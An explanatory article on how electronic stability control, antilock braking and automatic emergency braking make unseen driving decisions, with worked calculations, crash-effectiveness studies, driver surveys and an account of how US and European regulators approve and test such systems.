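# Driver-assistance and stability-control systems as opaque decision-makers, and how the automotive industry oversees them

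## Which decisions do cars make unseen, and who could review them?

Electronic stability control (ESC) brakes individual wheels and cuts engine power when a car turns more, or less, than the driver's steering implies. If a car enters a wet left-hand bend too fast, for example, its rear tyres may begin to slide, and its heading changes more quickly than the driver is steering. A computer detects the mismatch and briefly brakes only the right front wheel, which swings the nose back onto the intended path. This example closely follows one in *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Electronic Stability Control Systems; Controls and Displays* (2007), the rule that made ESC compulsory on new light vehicles in the United States. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which sets American vehicle safety standards and investigates defects, issued the rule. According to the rule,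 the measurements of the car's motion and the driver's steering begin to diverge before the driver can sense any loss of control, and the correction comes so fast that the driver perceives no need to steer differently. The driver may never learn that the system intervened.

A "decision" here is a command that a car's software issues without a person choosing it at that moment, and the word doesn't imply a mind. The software runs on electronic control units (ECUs), small computers that read sensors and command parts such as the brakes or throttle. Most such programs in ordinary cars belong to stability control or to driver assistance, which warns, brakes or steers while a human remains responsible for driving. An automated driving system (ADS) does the whole driving task while engaged, with no human supervising it.

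### What the systems decide

The antilock braking system (ABS) came first. Bosch's *Antilock braking system* dates series production of the German supplier's electronic four-wheel version to 1978. The electronic control unit monitors the speed of each wheel. A wheel that turns more slowly than the others is about to lock, and a locked wheel cannot steer, so the unit releases and reapplies that wheel's brake pressure up to 40 times a second. The driver still chooses when to brake and how hard, but cannot lock the wheel by pressing harder. If the ABS fails, the brakes work as they would without it and the wheels can skid, according to *The Safety Promise and Challenge of Automotive Electronics*, a 2012 study by the National Research Council, the research arm of the US National Academies.

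ESC followed in 1995, on the Mercedes S-Class. It uses the ABS wheel-speed sensors plus others, including one for yaw rate, which is how fast the car's heading changes. Bosch says that ESC compares the driver's steering with the car's actual path 25 times a second, and that 82 percent of new cars worldwide had it by 2020. Carmakers may fit an "ESC Off" control, so the driver can sometimes switch the function off beforehand, but nobody can veto an individual intervention.

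Automatic emergency braking can act when the driver has done nothing, on a judgement that the car will hit an obstacle ahead, whereas ABS and ESC adjust something the driver is already doing. Bosch's *From windshield wiper to e-bike ABS* dates the company's predictive version to 2010. At 62 mph a car covers about 28 metres every second, so the system has to decide within a second or two. A US standard issued in 2024 requires cars to avoid touching a vehicle ahead at speeds up to 62 mph. It also requires them to brake for an imminent collision at up to 90 mph, or 45 mph for a pedestrian, and to detect pedestrians in the dark, as the National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* sets out. It bars drivers from turning the function off, with a narrow exception for police vehicles, according to BodyShop Business' *NHTSA Issues Finalized Rule on Automatic Emergency Braking*. Major manufacturers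 do not have to comply until September 2029, and on 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed moving that deadline to September 2031. CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026) reports that the agency cited tests in which current systems struggled at high speed and in low light.

Lane keeping began as a warning system that used a forward camera to detect the painted lines and a sound to alert the driver when the car drifted. Later versions counter the drift with light braking or a small countersteering force. They act over seconds, and a driver who holds the wheel firmly can steer against them.

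The most recent systems in ordinary cars combine steering and speed control. Adaptive cruise control measures the gap to the vehicle ahead, usually by radar, calculates a safe following distance and maintains it with the throttle and brakes. With continuous lane keeping as well, the car does most of the moment-to-moment work of motorway driving. The driver can take over at any time by braking or steering, and remains responsible throughout. While it is on, the combined system continuously chooses the car's speed and position, whereas ESC may go months without intervening.

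### Four sources of opacity

The most obvious reason nobody reviews these decisions as they happen is speed. ESC runs its comparison about 25 times in the second or so that a driver needs to react. Carmakers could at least tell the driver afterwards, and most do. All 28 ESC-equipped vehicles that NHTSA looked at appeared to give a visual signal, usually a flashing symbol. It is doubtful whether this helps. In the agency's simulator study, drivers who got a flashing light typically glanced at the dashboard twice instead of once, though they lost control no more often. Drivers who got only a sound left the road about twice as often as the rest, a difference that was statistically significant for older drivers. NHTSA thought a single simulator study was too little evidence to justify a ban, and in the end it neither required nor prohibited a signal. In any case, a flashing light shows only that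 the system acted, not why, and it comes too late for the driver to object.

Secrecy is a separate obstacle. Carmakers and their suppliers treat their electronic architectures and development processes as proprietary, and suppliers provide the large majority of the electronics. A carmaker may therefore have the specification and test results for a braking module but not its source code, and outsiders have less. The committee behind the 2012 study visited four major carmakers and one leading supplier, which described robust practices. The National Research Council acknowledged that the committee still could not know whether the whole industry followed such practices or carried them out with equal diligence.

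Even if manufacturers disclosed all their code, reviewers could not test everything it might do. A luxury car of 2012 already contained tens of millions of lines of code spread over scores of ECUs, and the National Research Council called it well known that testing a large program in every possible state is physically impossible. If a controller reads ten sensors and each reading can take 256 values, there are $256^{10} = 2^{80}$ combinations, or about $1.2 \times 10^{24}$. Testing each one once, at a million tests a second, would take some 38 billion years, even without counting what the program remembers from a moment earlier or what other ECUs are sending it. Engineers therefore test a sample and design the system to fail safely when something unforeseen happens.

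Software trained on examples is hard to review for another reason. When engineers train software to recognise pedestrians in camera images, for instance, the rule that separates a pedestrian from a lamp post is encoded in many numerical weights that nobody wrote by hand. A reviewer could read every line of the program and still not find that rule written out.

The remedy depends on what prevents review. A recorder can preserve a decision that was too fast to watch, and a court order can lift secrecy. Neither makes it possible to check ten million lines of code or predict how a trained network will respond to a new image.

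### Broken, or working and wrong

The National Research Council described a stability-control recall from NHTSA's files. Corrosion in a connector disturbed the signal from the steering-wheel position sensor, so electronic stability control (ESC) could brake when nothing was wrong. The brake lights would not come on, and the car might be pulled out of its lane. The system normally detected the fault and shut ESC down in under a second, but when investigators deliberately fed in faulty signals, they found a range of sensor voltages in which detection could be delayed by several seconds. This was a malfunction, because a part failed and the program acted on a false reading. Engineers call protection against unreasonable risk from such failures functional safety, and the automotive standard for it is ISO 26262.

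Land Line's *NHTSA: Automatic emergency braking 'has not progressed' as expected* reports that some truck drivers told US regulators their trucks had braked for the shadow of an overpass or for a guardrail on a curve. If the camera, wiring and code were all working as designed, a mechanic would find nothing to replace, even though the decision to brake was wrong. Such cases belong to a field called safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), whose standard is ISO 21448. From the cab, it can be hard to tell whether a part has failed or a working system has made a wrong decision. NHTSA opened an investigation in May 2023 after 18 complaints that certain Freightliner trucks had braked with no obstacle in the road, some of them to a complete stop in a travel lane. The case was still open in November 2026.

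A reviewer should look for different evidence depending on whether a system malfunctioned or misjudged what it sensed. Onboard diagnostics detect malfunctions largely by checking for inconsistencies. If two pedal sensors give different readings, for example, the ECU stores a trouble code. Software can mistake a shadow for an obstacle without any such inconsistency, so there may be no code to find.

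### The possible reviewers

Drivers see the least of how the system works. They feel a jolt and perhaps notice a warning light, but cannot tell from either whether the car made the right decision. The National Research Council observed that drivers may misunderstand and be startled by such systems even when everything works as designed.

The carmaker sees the most, including the requirements, the test results, the repair records and whatever the supplier contract lets it inspect. In the ESC recall, the file on roughly 40,000 cars listed 58 complaints and four crashes, but 2,424 warranty repairs to the sensor connector. The carmaker had its own records of all those repairs, and they were a much stronger signal of the problem than the complaints and crashes.

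Manufacturers must send NHTSA counts of warranty claims, complaints, injuries and deaths, mostly every quarter, but the agency's analysts told the National Research Council that these data are not detailed enough to be the main way of spotting defects. They relied instead on complaints from vehicle owners, most of which came in through an online form or a telephone hotline. At the time of the study, a staff of nine, including one electrical engineer, screened more than 30,000 complaints a year. Once the agency opens an investigation, it can demand documents, examine returned parts and run its own tests. Software faults may leave no physical trace, however, so the agency may have only the driver's account of what happened.

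A court can get more access to a car's software than any other outsider. In a lawsuit, a judge can order a carmaker to show its source code to the other side's experts under strict confidentiality, as happened with Toyota's throttle software. But a court acts only after someone alleges harm, and it examines only the design in dispute. The experts' findings may never become public.

### Approval before sale, or the maker's own word

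In Europe and Japan, an authority must approve a car model before the maker may sell it, a process called type approval. The maker presents a representative vehicle and its documents, and a technical service, the test body that works for the authority, examines them. The authority approves the type if the results satisfy the rules, and the maker must then build later cars to match. Europe used type approval to make electronic stability control (ESC) compulsory for new vehicle types in November 2011 and for all newly registered cars three years later. However, the authority judges the type from a sample of tests and a set of documents, and does not see the individual decisions that millions of cars later make.

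In the United States, manufacturers certify their own cars, and no safety authority approves the design. The manufacturer declares that each vehicle complies with safety standards when delivering it to the dealer, and NHTSA can buy cars, test them and investigate afterwards. A car that meets every standard may still have a safety defect, but to force a recall the agency must show both the potential for a significant number of failures and an unreasonable risk to safety. It rarely forces one. From 2000 to about 2011 it ordered no passenger-car recalls, because manufacturers recalled voluntarily, often with an investigation already under way. Self-certification still constrains manufacturers, because they cannot lawfully sell cars they are unable to certify. NHTSA gave the fear that this would happen as one reason for delaying the emergency-braking deadline.

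### Results without methods

The 2012 study followed reports from drivers that their Toyotas had accelerated on their own. People suspected the electronics, and NHTSA could not answer them convincingly without help from NASA. The agency asked the Council how its oversight should change. The 16-member committee found, among other things, that US federal standards set minimum performance and leave manufacturers to decide how to design, test, engineer and build the electronics that deliver it.

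The accelerator standard is an example of a rule that specifies performance rather than design. It requires the throttle to return to idle when the driver lifts off the pedal, within one second for a light vehicle in all but extreme cold, and also when the connection between pedal and throttle fails. NHTSA wrote it in the early 1970s for cables and springs. When carmakers replaced the cable with sensors, a computer and a motor, the agency tried from 1995 to 2004 to write new language, then abandoned the effort and interpreted "disconnection" to include a severed wire. The rule still applied after a complete change of technology, which is the argument for writing rules this way, but it did not address whether the new computer's software was sound. The 2024 emergency-braking standard likewise sets speeds and requires the car to avoid contact, but does not prescribe how it should recognise a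 pedestrian.

The National Research Council compared the oversight of cars with that of aircraft. Like NHTSA, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) leaves design details largely to manufacturers, but it supervises their safety checks more closely. A company that wants to build a new aircraft type must first apply with a plan covering hazard assessment, safety analysis, software development and testing. The FAA must approve the safety plans before development can move to its next phase. It later approves the tests and audits both the procedures and the results. Carmakers may do comparable work, but they don't need NHTSA's approval for it.

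The comparison with aviation has limits. Aircraft systems must keep working through faults that a car can handle by stopping at the roadside. The FAA issues only a handful of new type certificates a year and keeps a large specialist staff for this work, yet it still delegates much of the detailed review to engineers employed by the manufacturers. Even the FAA mostly examines proxy evidence, meaning evidence about how a system was designed, tested or has performed, rather than the system's individual decisions. It does require more of this evidence than is required for cars, and at an earlier stage.

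The committee judged that aviation-style oversight of cars would need substantial justification and money, and possibly new legal authority, but acknowledged that increasingly autonomous vehicles might one day lead NHTSA towards it. The agency later proposed a modest step, a voluntary programme called AV STEP for reviewing vehicles with automated driving systems. It withdrew the proposal on 26 June 2026, according to Mondaq's *NHTSA Proposes Updates To Federal Brake Standards For Autonomous Vehicles*.

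## How does stability control decide to brake a wheel?

When ESC brakes the right front wheel of a car sliding in a left-hand bend, the command comes from a calculation short enough to do by hand. Van Zanten, Erhardt and Pfaff published its outline in 1995 in *VDC, The Vehicle Dynamics Control System of Bosch*. A computer works out the motion the driver wants from the steering angle, accelerator pedal and brake pressure, and the actual motion from the yaw rate and lateral (sideways) acceleration. It then adjusts the engine torque and the brake pressure at the wheels to reduce the difference.

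The IEEE Control Systems Society (2019), an association of control engineers, lists eleven trade names for ESC, including StabiliTrak and AdvanceTrac, and notes that the products use different actuators and are triggered by different conditions. An outsider who understands the method may therefore still not know exactly when a particular car will act.

### Inferring what the driver wants

Sensors measure the steering angle, the yaw rate, the lateral acceleration and the speed of each wheel. *Vehicle Dynamics and Control*, a lecture from Linköping University in Sweden, also derives the car's forward speed from the wheel speeds. It notes that the choice of wheel matters, because a locking or spinning wheel gives a false speed.

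No sensor measures the driver's intention. The program infers it by calculating how fast the car would turn if the driver held the same steering angle steadily on a road with plenty of grip. To follow a circle of radius $R$ at speed $v$, the front wheels need an angle of

$$\delta = \frac{L}{R} + \frac{K v^2}{R}$$

where $L$ is the wheelbase, the distance between the axles. The first term is pure geometry and is nearly enough by itself at walking pace. The second is the extra steering that a typical car needs as it goes faster, and the constant $K$ depends on how the car's weight sits on its axles and how stiff its tyres are. A car going round that circle has a yaw rate of $v/R$, so eliminating $R$ gives the yaw rate that the steering implies:

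$$\omega_{\text{steer}} = \frac{v\,\delta}{L + K v^2}$$

Take a car with a wheelbase of 2.7 m and $K = 0.00432$ s²/m, travelling at 25 m/s (90 km/h) with its front wheels turned by 0.04 radians (2.3 degrees). The top of the fraction is 1.0. The bottom is 2.7 + 2.7 = 5.4, so at this speed the car turns at half the rate given by geometry alone. The driver is in effect asking for a turning rate of 0.185 radians per second (10.6 degrees per second), which corresponds to a curve of 135 m radius.

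The calculated yaw rate is only as accurate as the program's value of $K$, which is set for particular tyres. If a new set raised the car's actual $K$ by a fifth, the car would turn at 9.6 degrees per second, but the program would still calculate 10.6. *Extended Pacejka Tire Model for Enhanced Vehicle Stability Control* (2023) used simulations to compare ESC with and without updates to its tyre model. Updating the model kept the car closer to the intended yaw rate and made it more stable.

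### Why the computer may pursue a different target

In a skid, the driver's steering is a poor guide to what is possible. Many drivers turn the steering wheel too violently, according to the Linköping lecture, and the formula then produces an equally extreme target. The lecture's remedy is to limit the target to what the road can support.

Tyres cannot push a car sideways with an acceleration greater than $\mu g$, where $g$ is 9.81 m/s² and $\mu$ is the coefficient of friction, roughly 0.9 on dry asphalt and 0.3 on snow. In a steady turn the lateral acceleration equals speed times yaw rate, so the yaw rate cannot stay above $\mu g / v$. A car that is starting to skid is also gaining or losing sideways speed. The lecture sets aside 15 percent of the available acceleration for that, which gives

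$$\omega_{\max} = \frac{0.85\,\mu g}{v}$$

*Planning and Tracking Control of Full Drive-by-Wire Electric Vehicles in Unstructured Scenario* (2023) uses the same limit of 0.85, but as a safety margin. Since the two sources give different reasons for the same figure, it is evidently a convenient allowance that engineers choose.

On snow, the example car's limit is 0.85 × 0.3 × 9.81 / 25 = 0.100 radians per second, or 5.7 degrees per second. The driver is steering for 10.6 degrees per second, but the computer uses the smaller number as its target, which gives a curve of 250 m radius instead of 135 m. No controller could deliver the tighter curve, because at this speed it needs a lateral acceleration of 4.6 m/s² and snow allows at most 2.9. On dry asphalt the limit would be 17.2 degrees per second, so the computer would use the driver's 10.6.

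### From a mismatch to a braked wheel

Matching the yaw rate is not enough to keep a car on its path. On a slippery road a car can rotate at exactly the right rate while sliding off sideways. The lecture therefore adds a second quantity, sideslip, which is the angle between the direction the car points and the direction it travels. The computer compares both with their targets and calculates a correcting moment, the twist it needs to apply to the car:

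$$\Delta M = k_1(\beta_{\text{target}} - \beta) + k_2(\omega_{\text{target}} - \omega)$$

Here $\beta$ is the sideslip and $\omega$ is the measured yaw rate. Engineers tune $k_1$ and $k_2$ by experiment. The sideslip target has its own limit of about 10 degrees on asphalt and 4 degrees on packed snow. However, students in the Linköping laboratory get good results by setting the target to zero.

A real car never matches its targets exactly, so a program that acted on every difference would brake slightly all the time and waste fuel. In the lecture's design, the program ignores any correcting moment below a threshold, so it does not intervene in normal driving. *Stability Control for Real World Testing in Autonomous Racing* (2026) describes a different trigger on a self-driving race car. The program first smooths the yaw-rate and sideslip errors to reduce the effect of noise, then activates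 ESC when they exceed thresholds that depend on speed. The thresholds are higher in slow, tight corners, where a car naturally rotates faster. Two cars with the same sensors and formula can therefore behave differently because their engineers chose different thresholds.

Sources also differ on how often ESC makes the comparison. Transport Canada's public information film *Electronic Stability Control (ESC)* gives a rate of 100 times a second, while Bosch gives 25. At 25 m/s, a car travels 25 cm between comparisons at the first rate and 1 metre at the second.

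The computer chooses which wheel to brake based on whether the car is turning too much or too little. In oversteer, the rear tyres slide and the car turns more than the target, so the computer brakes the front wheel on the outside of the bend. The drag on that side pulls the nose outwards, and because a braked tyre has less grip left for cornering, the front of the car is also pulled less strongly into the bend. In understeer, the front tyres slide and the car turns too little, so the computer brakes the rear wheel on the inside. The drag pulls the nose inwards, and the rear tyre's reduced grip lets the tail swing out slightly, which also helps the car turn. Braking the inside front wheel would create a similar drag but reduce cornering grip at the front, where the tyres are already sliding.

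Suppose the example car is turning left on snow and its tail starts to slide. It is rotating at 9.3 degrees per second, 3.6 above the target. The computer applies 1,000 N of braking at the right front wheel, 0.78 m from the car's centreline, which produces a moment of 780 N m. If the car's yaw inertia (its resistance to changes in rotation) is 2,500 kg m², the rotation slows by 780 / 2,500 = 0.312 radians per second every second. After 0.2 seconds the yaw rate has fallen by 0.062 radians per second, or about 3.6 degrees per second, which removes the excess. If the car weighs 1,500 kg, the braking has slowed it by only about half a kilometre per hour, which helps explain why a driver might not notice.

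This calculation treats the brake force as instant and constant, although hydraulic pressure takes time to build. It ignores the sideways forces at all four tyres, which may still be turning the car while the brake works against them. It also assumes the front wheel points straight ahead. If the front axle is 1.2 m ahead of the centre of mass, the steering angle lengthens the lever arm from 0.78 m to about 0.83 m and makes the braking slightly more effective. On snow, 1,000 N is close to the limit for a tyre. A wheel carrying 4,000 N can transmit at most 1,200 N there in all directions combined, which leaves about 660 N for cornering.

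ESC also cuts engine power if the driven wheels are sliding or the car is going too fast. A tyre that is no longer pushing the car forwards has more grip to stop it sliding sideways.

### Friction and sideslip are estimates

The example assumed $\mu = 0.3$, but an ordinary car has no friction sensor. The method in the Linköping lecture estimates $\mu$ when the tyres begin to slide. They are then using all the available grip, so the lateral acceleration is approximately $\mu g$. The program therefore needs a separate way to detect the start of a skid. An estimate made on snow may also be out of date a second later, when the car is 25 m further on and perhaps on cleared asphalt.

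With the same sensor readings, an error in the friction estimate can reverse the correction as well as change its strength. Suppose the program had estimated the friction at 0.6 instead of 0.3. The limit would be 11.5 degrees per second, so the target would stay at the driver's 10.6. The car, turning at 9.3, would then appear to be turning too little. If the program relied on yaw rate alone and the difference was above its threshold, it would brake the left rear wheel and increase the rotation instead of reducing it.

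Sideslip guards against this mistake, since a growing angle shows that the car is sliding. But the program has to estimate sideslip as well. In the lecture's simplest version, it adds up the lateral acceleration over time to get the sideways speed, then compares that with the forward speed, so small errors accumulate. A road that tilts sideways by one degree adds about 0.17 m/s² of gravity to the accelerometer's reading. After five seconds, a program that did not correct for the tilt would calculate a sideways speed of 0.86 m/s for a car that was not moving sideways. At a forward speed of 25 m/s, that is a false sideslip of 2 degrees, half the limit on packed snow. The lecture recommends an observer, a mathematical model of the car that runs alongside the measurements and corrects the estimates. This reduces the drift but makes the result depend on another set of assumptions about the car.

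ESC therefore intervenes based on estimates of what the driver intends, how much grip the road offers and how much the car is sliding. The driver sees none of these estimates. The 1995 Bosch design included a safety concept that monitored the components and the software, but the friction estimate can be wrong even when every component is working. To judge whether a particular intervention was right, a reviewer would need both the formula and the estimates at that moment.

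### What drivers know

*Car drivers perceptions of Electronic Stability Control (ESC) and Anti-lock Braking Systems* (Vadeby, 2009) describes a postal survey sent in autumn 2008 to the drivers of 2,000 Swedish cars, half with ESC and half without, to which 959 replied. Among those with ESC, 90 percent knew they had it, but more than 35 percent of those without it wrongly believed they did. All the cars had ABS, and some drivers may have confused the two systems.

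That false belief could be dangerous if it leads drivers to take more risks, since a system the car doesn't have can't help them in a skid. Vadeby asked drivers how likely they were to drive at 90 km/h on a badly rutted country road in pouring rain, first imagining that they had ESC and then that they did not. They were more willing to do it with ESC. *Car drivers' perceptions of electronic stability control (ESC) systems* (2011) also found that drivers reported driving more carelessly when they believed they had it. These are questionnaire answers, and Vadeby cautioned that nobody had observed how the drivers actually behaved.

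Awareness was much lower in Canada. The Traffic Injury Research Foundation polled drivers there between November 2011 and January 2012, just after ESC became compulsory on new cars, according to Insurance-Canada.ca's *More knowledge of modern vehicle safety features can benefit Canadians* (2012). Canadian Auto Dealer's *Canadian consumers ill-informed about vehicle safety systems* reported that fewer than a third of the 2,506 respondents were familiar with ESC. ABS was better known. The many trade names for ESC probably contributed to the low awareness. The Canadian and Swedish figures are not directly comparable, because knowing that one's own car has a feature is different from being familiar with the feature in general.

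### What drivers feel

ABS is easier to notice than ESC because it can make the brake pedal vibrate under the driver's foot, but many drivers have mistaken the vibration for a fault. Mazzae, Garrott and Snyder (2001), in *NHTSA Light Vehicle Antilock Brake System Research Program Task 2*, reported a telephone survey of about 3,500 American households in early 1999. In it, 45.9 percent of drivers (55 percent of those under 26) said a vibrating pedal meant something was wrong with the system, and only 33.5 percent said it was normal. A clicking noise under hard braking is also normal in some cars, but 43.3 percent thought it was a malfunction.

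Many didn't know how to use the brakes either. Only 27.8 percent said that pressing the pedal as hard as possible would stop an ABS car in the shortest distance on a smooth dry road. Nearly half recommended light pressure. If the pedal began to vibrate, 42 percent would correctly hold or increase the pressure.

NHTSA commissioned the survey after an early analysis found that cars with ABS had 28 percent more fatal run-off-road crashes, which almost cancelled the benefit in other crashes. The agency wondered whether drivers were misusing the brakes. One theory was that the vibration startled them into lifting their foot off the pedal. A later analysis, published in 2000, found that ABS appeared to reduce run-off-road crashes.

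NHTSA tested this on a track (Mazzae, Barickman and colleagues, 1999, *Driver Crash Avoidance Behavior with ABS in an Intersection Incursion Scenario*). The researchers told volunteers that the study was about ordinary driving, then slid a foam replica of a car six feet into their lane at a junction. They tested 192 people on dry asphalt and 53 on a wet, slippery surface, none of whom had ever activated ABS. Some drove a Chevrolet Lumina with gentle ABS pedal feedback, and others drove a Ford Taurus whose pedal vibrated strongly. A quick review of the video recordings showed no sign that anyone had pulled their foot away in surprise or tried to pump the brakes.

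The wet trials are better evidence on this point. Only 31 percent of the volunteers on dry asphalt braked hard enough to activate ABS or lock a wheel, compared with 96 percent on the wet surface, so most drivers in the dry trials had no vibration to react to. In the wet trials, 58 percent of the 36 drivers with ABS hit the foam car, as did all 17 drivers with conventional brakes. Among the ABS drivers, 44 percent of those with strong pedal vibration crashed, compared with 72 percent of those with gentle vibration, but each group had only 18 drivers and the difference was not statistically significant. The results don't support the idea that a strong vibration makes drivers brake badly.

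The survey and the track test may be consistent. Someone answering a telephone survey has time to wonder what a vibrating pedal means, while a driver with a car two and a half seconds ahead has a strong reason to keep braking. Drivers can evidently misunderstand the signal and still respond correctly in an emergency, although one staged event at 35 or 45 mph cannot show how they respond on an icy hill.

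WardsAuto, a trade publication, reported that drivers new to ABS often eased off the brake when the pedal kicked back, and that engineers were working to remove the pulsation. By 2001, Mazzae and her colleagues noted that many later systems gave less pedal feedback than those in use at the time of the survey. A smoother pedal gives a nervous driver less reason to ease off, but also makes it harder to tell that the computer is controlling the brakes.

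## How did regulators approve stability control without examining its program?

NHTSA could make ESC compulsory without reading its program because it judged the system by counting crashes. Drivers' opinions were little use, since most drivers cannot say whether ESC has ever helped them. By 2004 Mercedes-Benz, BMW and a few other makers had been fitting ESC as standard for several years, so the agency could compare particular models built before and after the change. It found large reductions in crashes. In 2007 it issued Standard 126, which requires every new light vehicle to have a system at least as capable as the ones that had produced those reductions.

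### Counting crashes

The agency did not know how far the cars with ESC had been driven, so in its preliminary study it compared single-vehicle crashes with multi-vehicle crashes, which it assumed ESC did not affect. In data from five states, cars without ESC had 1,483 single-vehicle crashes and 19,444 multi-vehicle crashes, or 7.6 single-vehicle crashes per 100 multi-vehicle crashes. Later versions of the same models, with ESC, had 699 and 14,090, or 5.0 per 100, a reduction of 35 percent.

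The assumption was not quite right, because a skidding car may hit another car. An updated study, with data from seven states, used a stricter comparison group: vehicles that were parked, reversing, moving at less than 10 mph, hit from behind, or not at fault on a dry road. NHTSA based the rule on these estimates, shown with their 90 percent confidence intervals:

| Single-vehicle crashes | Reduction, cars | Reduction, SUVs |
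|---|---|---|
| All | 34% (20–46) | 59% (47–68) |
| Rollovers | 71% (60–78) | 84% (75–90) |
| Fatal | 35% (20–51) | 67% (55–78) |
| Fatal rollovers | 69% (52–87) | 88% (81–95) |

The bottom row is based on only 12 crashes for cars with ESC and nine for SUVs. Many of the vehicles were luxury models, and none were pickups or minivans. Cars with ESC had 34 percent fewer collisions with pedestrians, cyclists and animals, but SUVs showed no such benefit, and neither did cars in the fatal-crash data. ESC seems unlikely to matter much in those collisions, so either chance or some other difference between the older and newer cars may have affected the figures.

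Researchers at the University of Iowa avoided the problem of comparing older cars with newer ones by testing ESC in a simulator. They put 120 ordinary drivers through three emergencies, with ESC switched on for half the drivers and off for the rest. Drivers lost control in 50 of 179 runs without ESC and in six of 179 runs with it. Simulator driving differs from driving on a road, but the result is consistent with the crash data.

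NHTSA estimated that ESC would save 5,300 to 9,600 lives a year once every light vehicle had it. It credited only 1,547 to 2,534 of those to the rule, since carmakers already planned to fit ESC to 71 percent of their 2011 models. The effect on crashes overall was much smaller than the table might suggest, because most crashes do not begin with a skid. In the final version of the crash study, published later in 2007, police-reported crashes fell by 8 percent for cars and 10 percent for light trucks and vans.

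NHTSA's *Crash Prevention Effectiveness of Light-Vehicle Electronic Stability Control* (2011) updated the comparison with more models and several more years of crashes. It used only models that went straight from no ESC to standard ESC, because a vehicle identification number generally does not show whether the vehicle has optional ESC.

The most recent evaluation, Webb's *Evaluation of Electronic Stability Control* (2025), covers crashes from 2013 to 2015. It compares 122 models before and after they gained ESC, using single-vehicle crashes in which the vehicle rolled over straight away or after tripping on something such as a kerb. After adjusting for speed and body type, Webb estimated that ESC reduced the risk by 47.7 percent (95 percent confidence interval: 16 to 67 percent). The abstract also gives 51.6 percent, which misreads an odds ratio of 0.516, a reduction of 48.4 percent. The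 model excludes about half the vehicles because their speeds were not recorded.

The new estimate is lower than the 2007 estimates, but Webb warns that the methods differ too much for a direct comparison. The new estimate also measures the effect of ESC in general, not of Standard 126, because Webb did not determine whether any particular system met the required performance.

### Defining the equipment as well as the result

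The American accelerator standard sets a result and leaves the design to the carmaker. NHTSA was unwilling to do the same for ESC because it thought that devising a single test that carmakers could pass only with ESC was almost impossible. A carmaker might, for example, tune a car without ESC so that it did not spin in the test manoeuvre but gave drivers no help in any other. The agency cited as a precedent a 1998 settlement between the US government and seven makers of heavy diesel engines, over engines that met emission limits in the laboratory but ran with their emission controls off on the highway.

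NHTSA's *Standard No. 126; Electronic stability control systems* (2014) begins by defining the system a car must have. The system must be computer-controlled, be able to brake each of the four wheels separately, and limit both oversteer and understeer. It must also determine the yaw rate, estimate the sideslip or how fast it is changing, monitor the driver's steering, and be able to change the engine's torque. It must work at all speeds above 20 km/h, whether the car is accelerating, coasting or braking, except in reverse or while the system is starting up.

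The crash study influenced this list. NHTSA added engine control to its original proposal after critics pointed out that most vehicles in the study had it and that it had probably contributed to the benefits. The agency excluded systems that brake only two wheels because they cannot correct understeer, even though these systems had also reduced crashes. It declined to require roll stability control, which brakes a wheel when the body leans dangerously, because no vehicle in the study had it and there was no evidence of what it would add.

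Some suppliers objected that the definition would hold back better designs. BorgWarner and Delphi wanted credit for systems that steady a car by steering it or by sending more drive to one wheel. The agency replied that nobody had supplied data showing that these saved lives, and that anyone with a better technology could petition for a change. It accepted that the rule might discourage some future inventions but judged that the benefits outweighed this drawback.

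Safety groups made the opposite complaint. Public Citizen said the rule would merely ratify the status quo, and Consumers Union, which had tested 179 vehicles with ESC, reported that some systems reacted slowly or intervened too often in normal driving. The agency's own estimate that about 98 percent of existing ESC vehicles would comply supported their complaint. But the agency aimed to extend systems that had already worked to cars that lacked them, which did not require improving the best ones.

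### The steering test

The required test is called the sine with dwell, after its steering pattern. A machine turns the steering wheel one way and then the other, as in a sudden lane change, holds it for half a second at the second extreme, and returns it to straight ahead. The movement takes just under two seconds. According to NHTSA, it is severe enough to make most vehicles without ESC spin out.

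Cars differ in how sharply they respond to the steering wheel, so technicians first measure the angle $A$ that the wheel must turn to produce a sideways acceleration of 0.3 g at 80 km/h. For an ordinary car it is about 30 degrees. The car then coasts at 80 km/h while the machine performs the manoeuvre at $1.5A$, or 45 degrees. Each later run adds $0.5A$, or 15 degrees, until the last one reaches 270 degrees. The technicians repeat this series of 16 runs with the first turn in the opposite direction.

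The car must pass two stability marks on every run. Both compare its yaw rate after the wheel has returned to straight ahead with the peak it reached after the steering reversed:

$$\omega(1\text{ s}) \le 0.35\,\omega_{\text{peak}}, \qquad \omega(1.75\text{ s}) \le 0.20\,\omega_{\text{peak}}$$

Suppose the car's yaw rate peaks at 40 degrees per second. At 80 km/h a dry road can sustain a steady yaw rate of only about 23 degrees per second, so the car is rotating faster than its path can curve. To pass, its yaw rate must be no more than 14 degrees per second one second after the wheel is straight, and no more than 8 after 1.75 seconds. A car whose yaw rate falls to 13 and then 9 meets the first limit but fails the second, because it is still rotating too fast after the driver has straightened the wheel.

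A car that barely responded to its steering could easily pass both marks but would be useless for avoiding an obstacle. The standard therefore also requires a car weighing up to 3,500 kg fully loaded to move at least 1.83 m sideways, half the width of a 12-foot lane, within 1.07 seconds of the start of steering. The steering reaches its second extreme at that moment. Heavier vehicles must move only 1.52 m. Both distances apply to runs with a steering angle of at least $5A$, which is 150 degrees for the example car.

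NHTSA set this requirement because it had found a mid-sized SUV whose roll stability control restrained it so much that it moved sideways less than a stretched limousine could. The carmakers' associations thought the original requirement too demanding, although none of the 62 vehicles that the agency and the industry tested had failed it. They argued that temperature and the choice of track affect the result, so a maker needs a margin to be sure of passing. The agency kept the 1.83 m requirement for most vehicles and relaxed it for heavy ones.

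### Why understeer has no test

The sine with dwell maneuver provokes oversteer. ESC must also control understeer, but Standard 126 has no test for it. Existing understeer tests measure handling in ordinary cornering, when ESC should not act.

NHTSA explained why it could not simply write a new test for understeer. Carmakers often program SUVs not to correct understeer on dry roads, for fear that braking a wheel would tip the vehicle over. A test would therefore need a slippery surface, and slippery surfaces are hard to reproduce. The friction of wet asphalt changes with wind, sunlight and the time between runs, and the sealants that make it slicker wear away. Wet basalt tile is more durable but extremely expensive, and it is almost as slippery as ice. A system tuned for basalt might be too aggressive on an ordinary wet road.

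The result of an understeer test would be hard to judge even on a perfect surface. When the front tyres have run out of grip, the best ESC can achieve is a controlled drift towards the outside of the bend, which looks much like the understeer it is supposed to limit. After the oversteer test, by contrast, the car should stop rotating, so any remaining rotation is easy to see.

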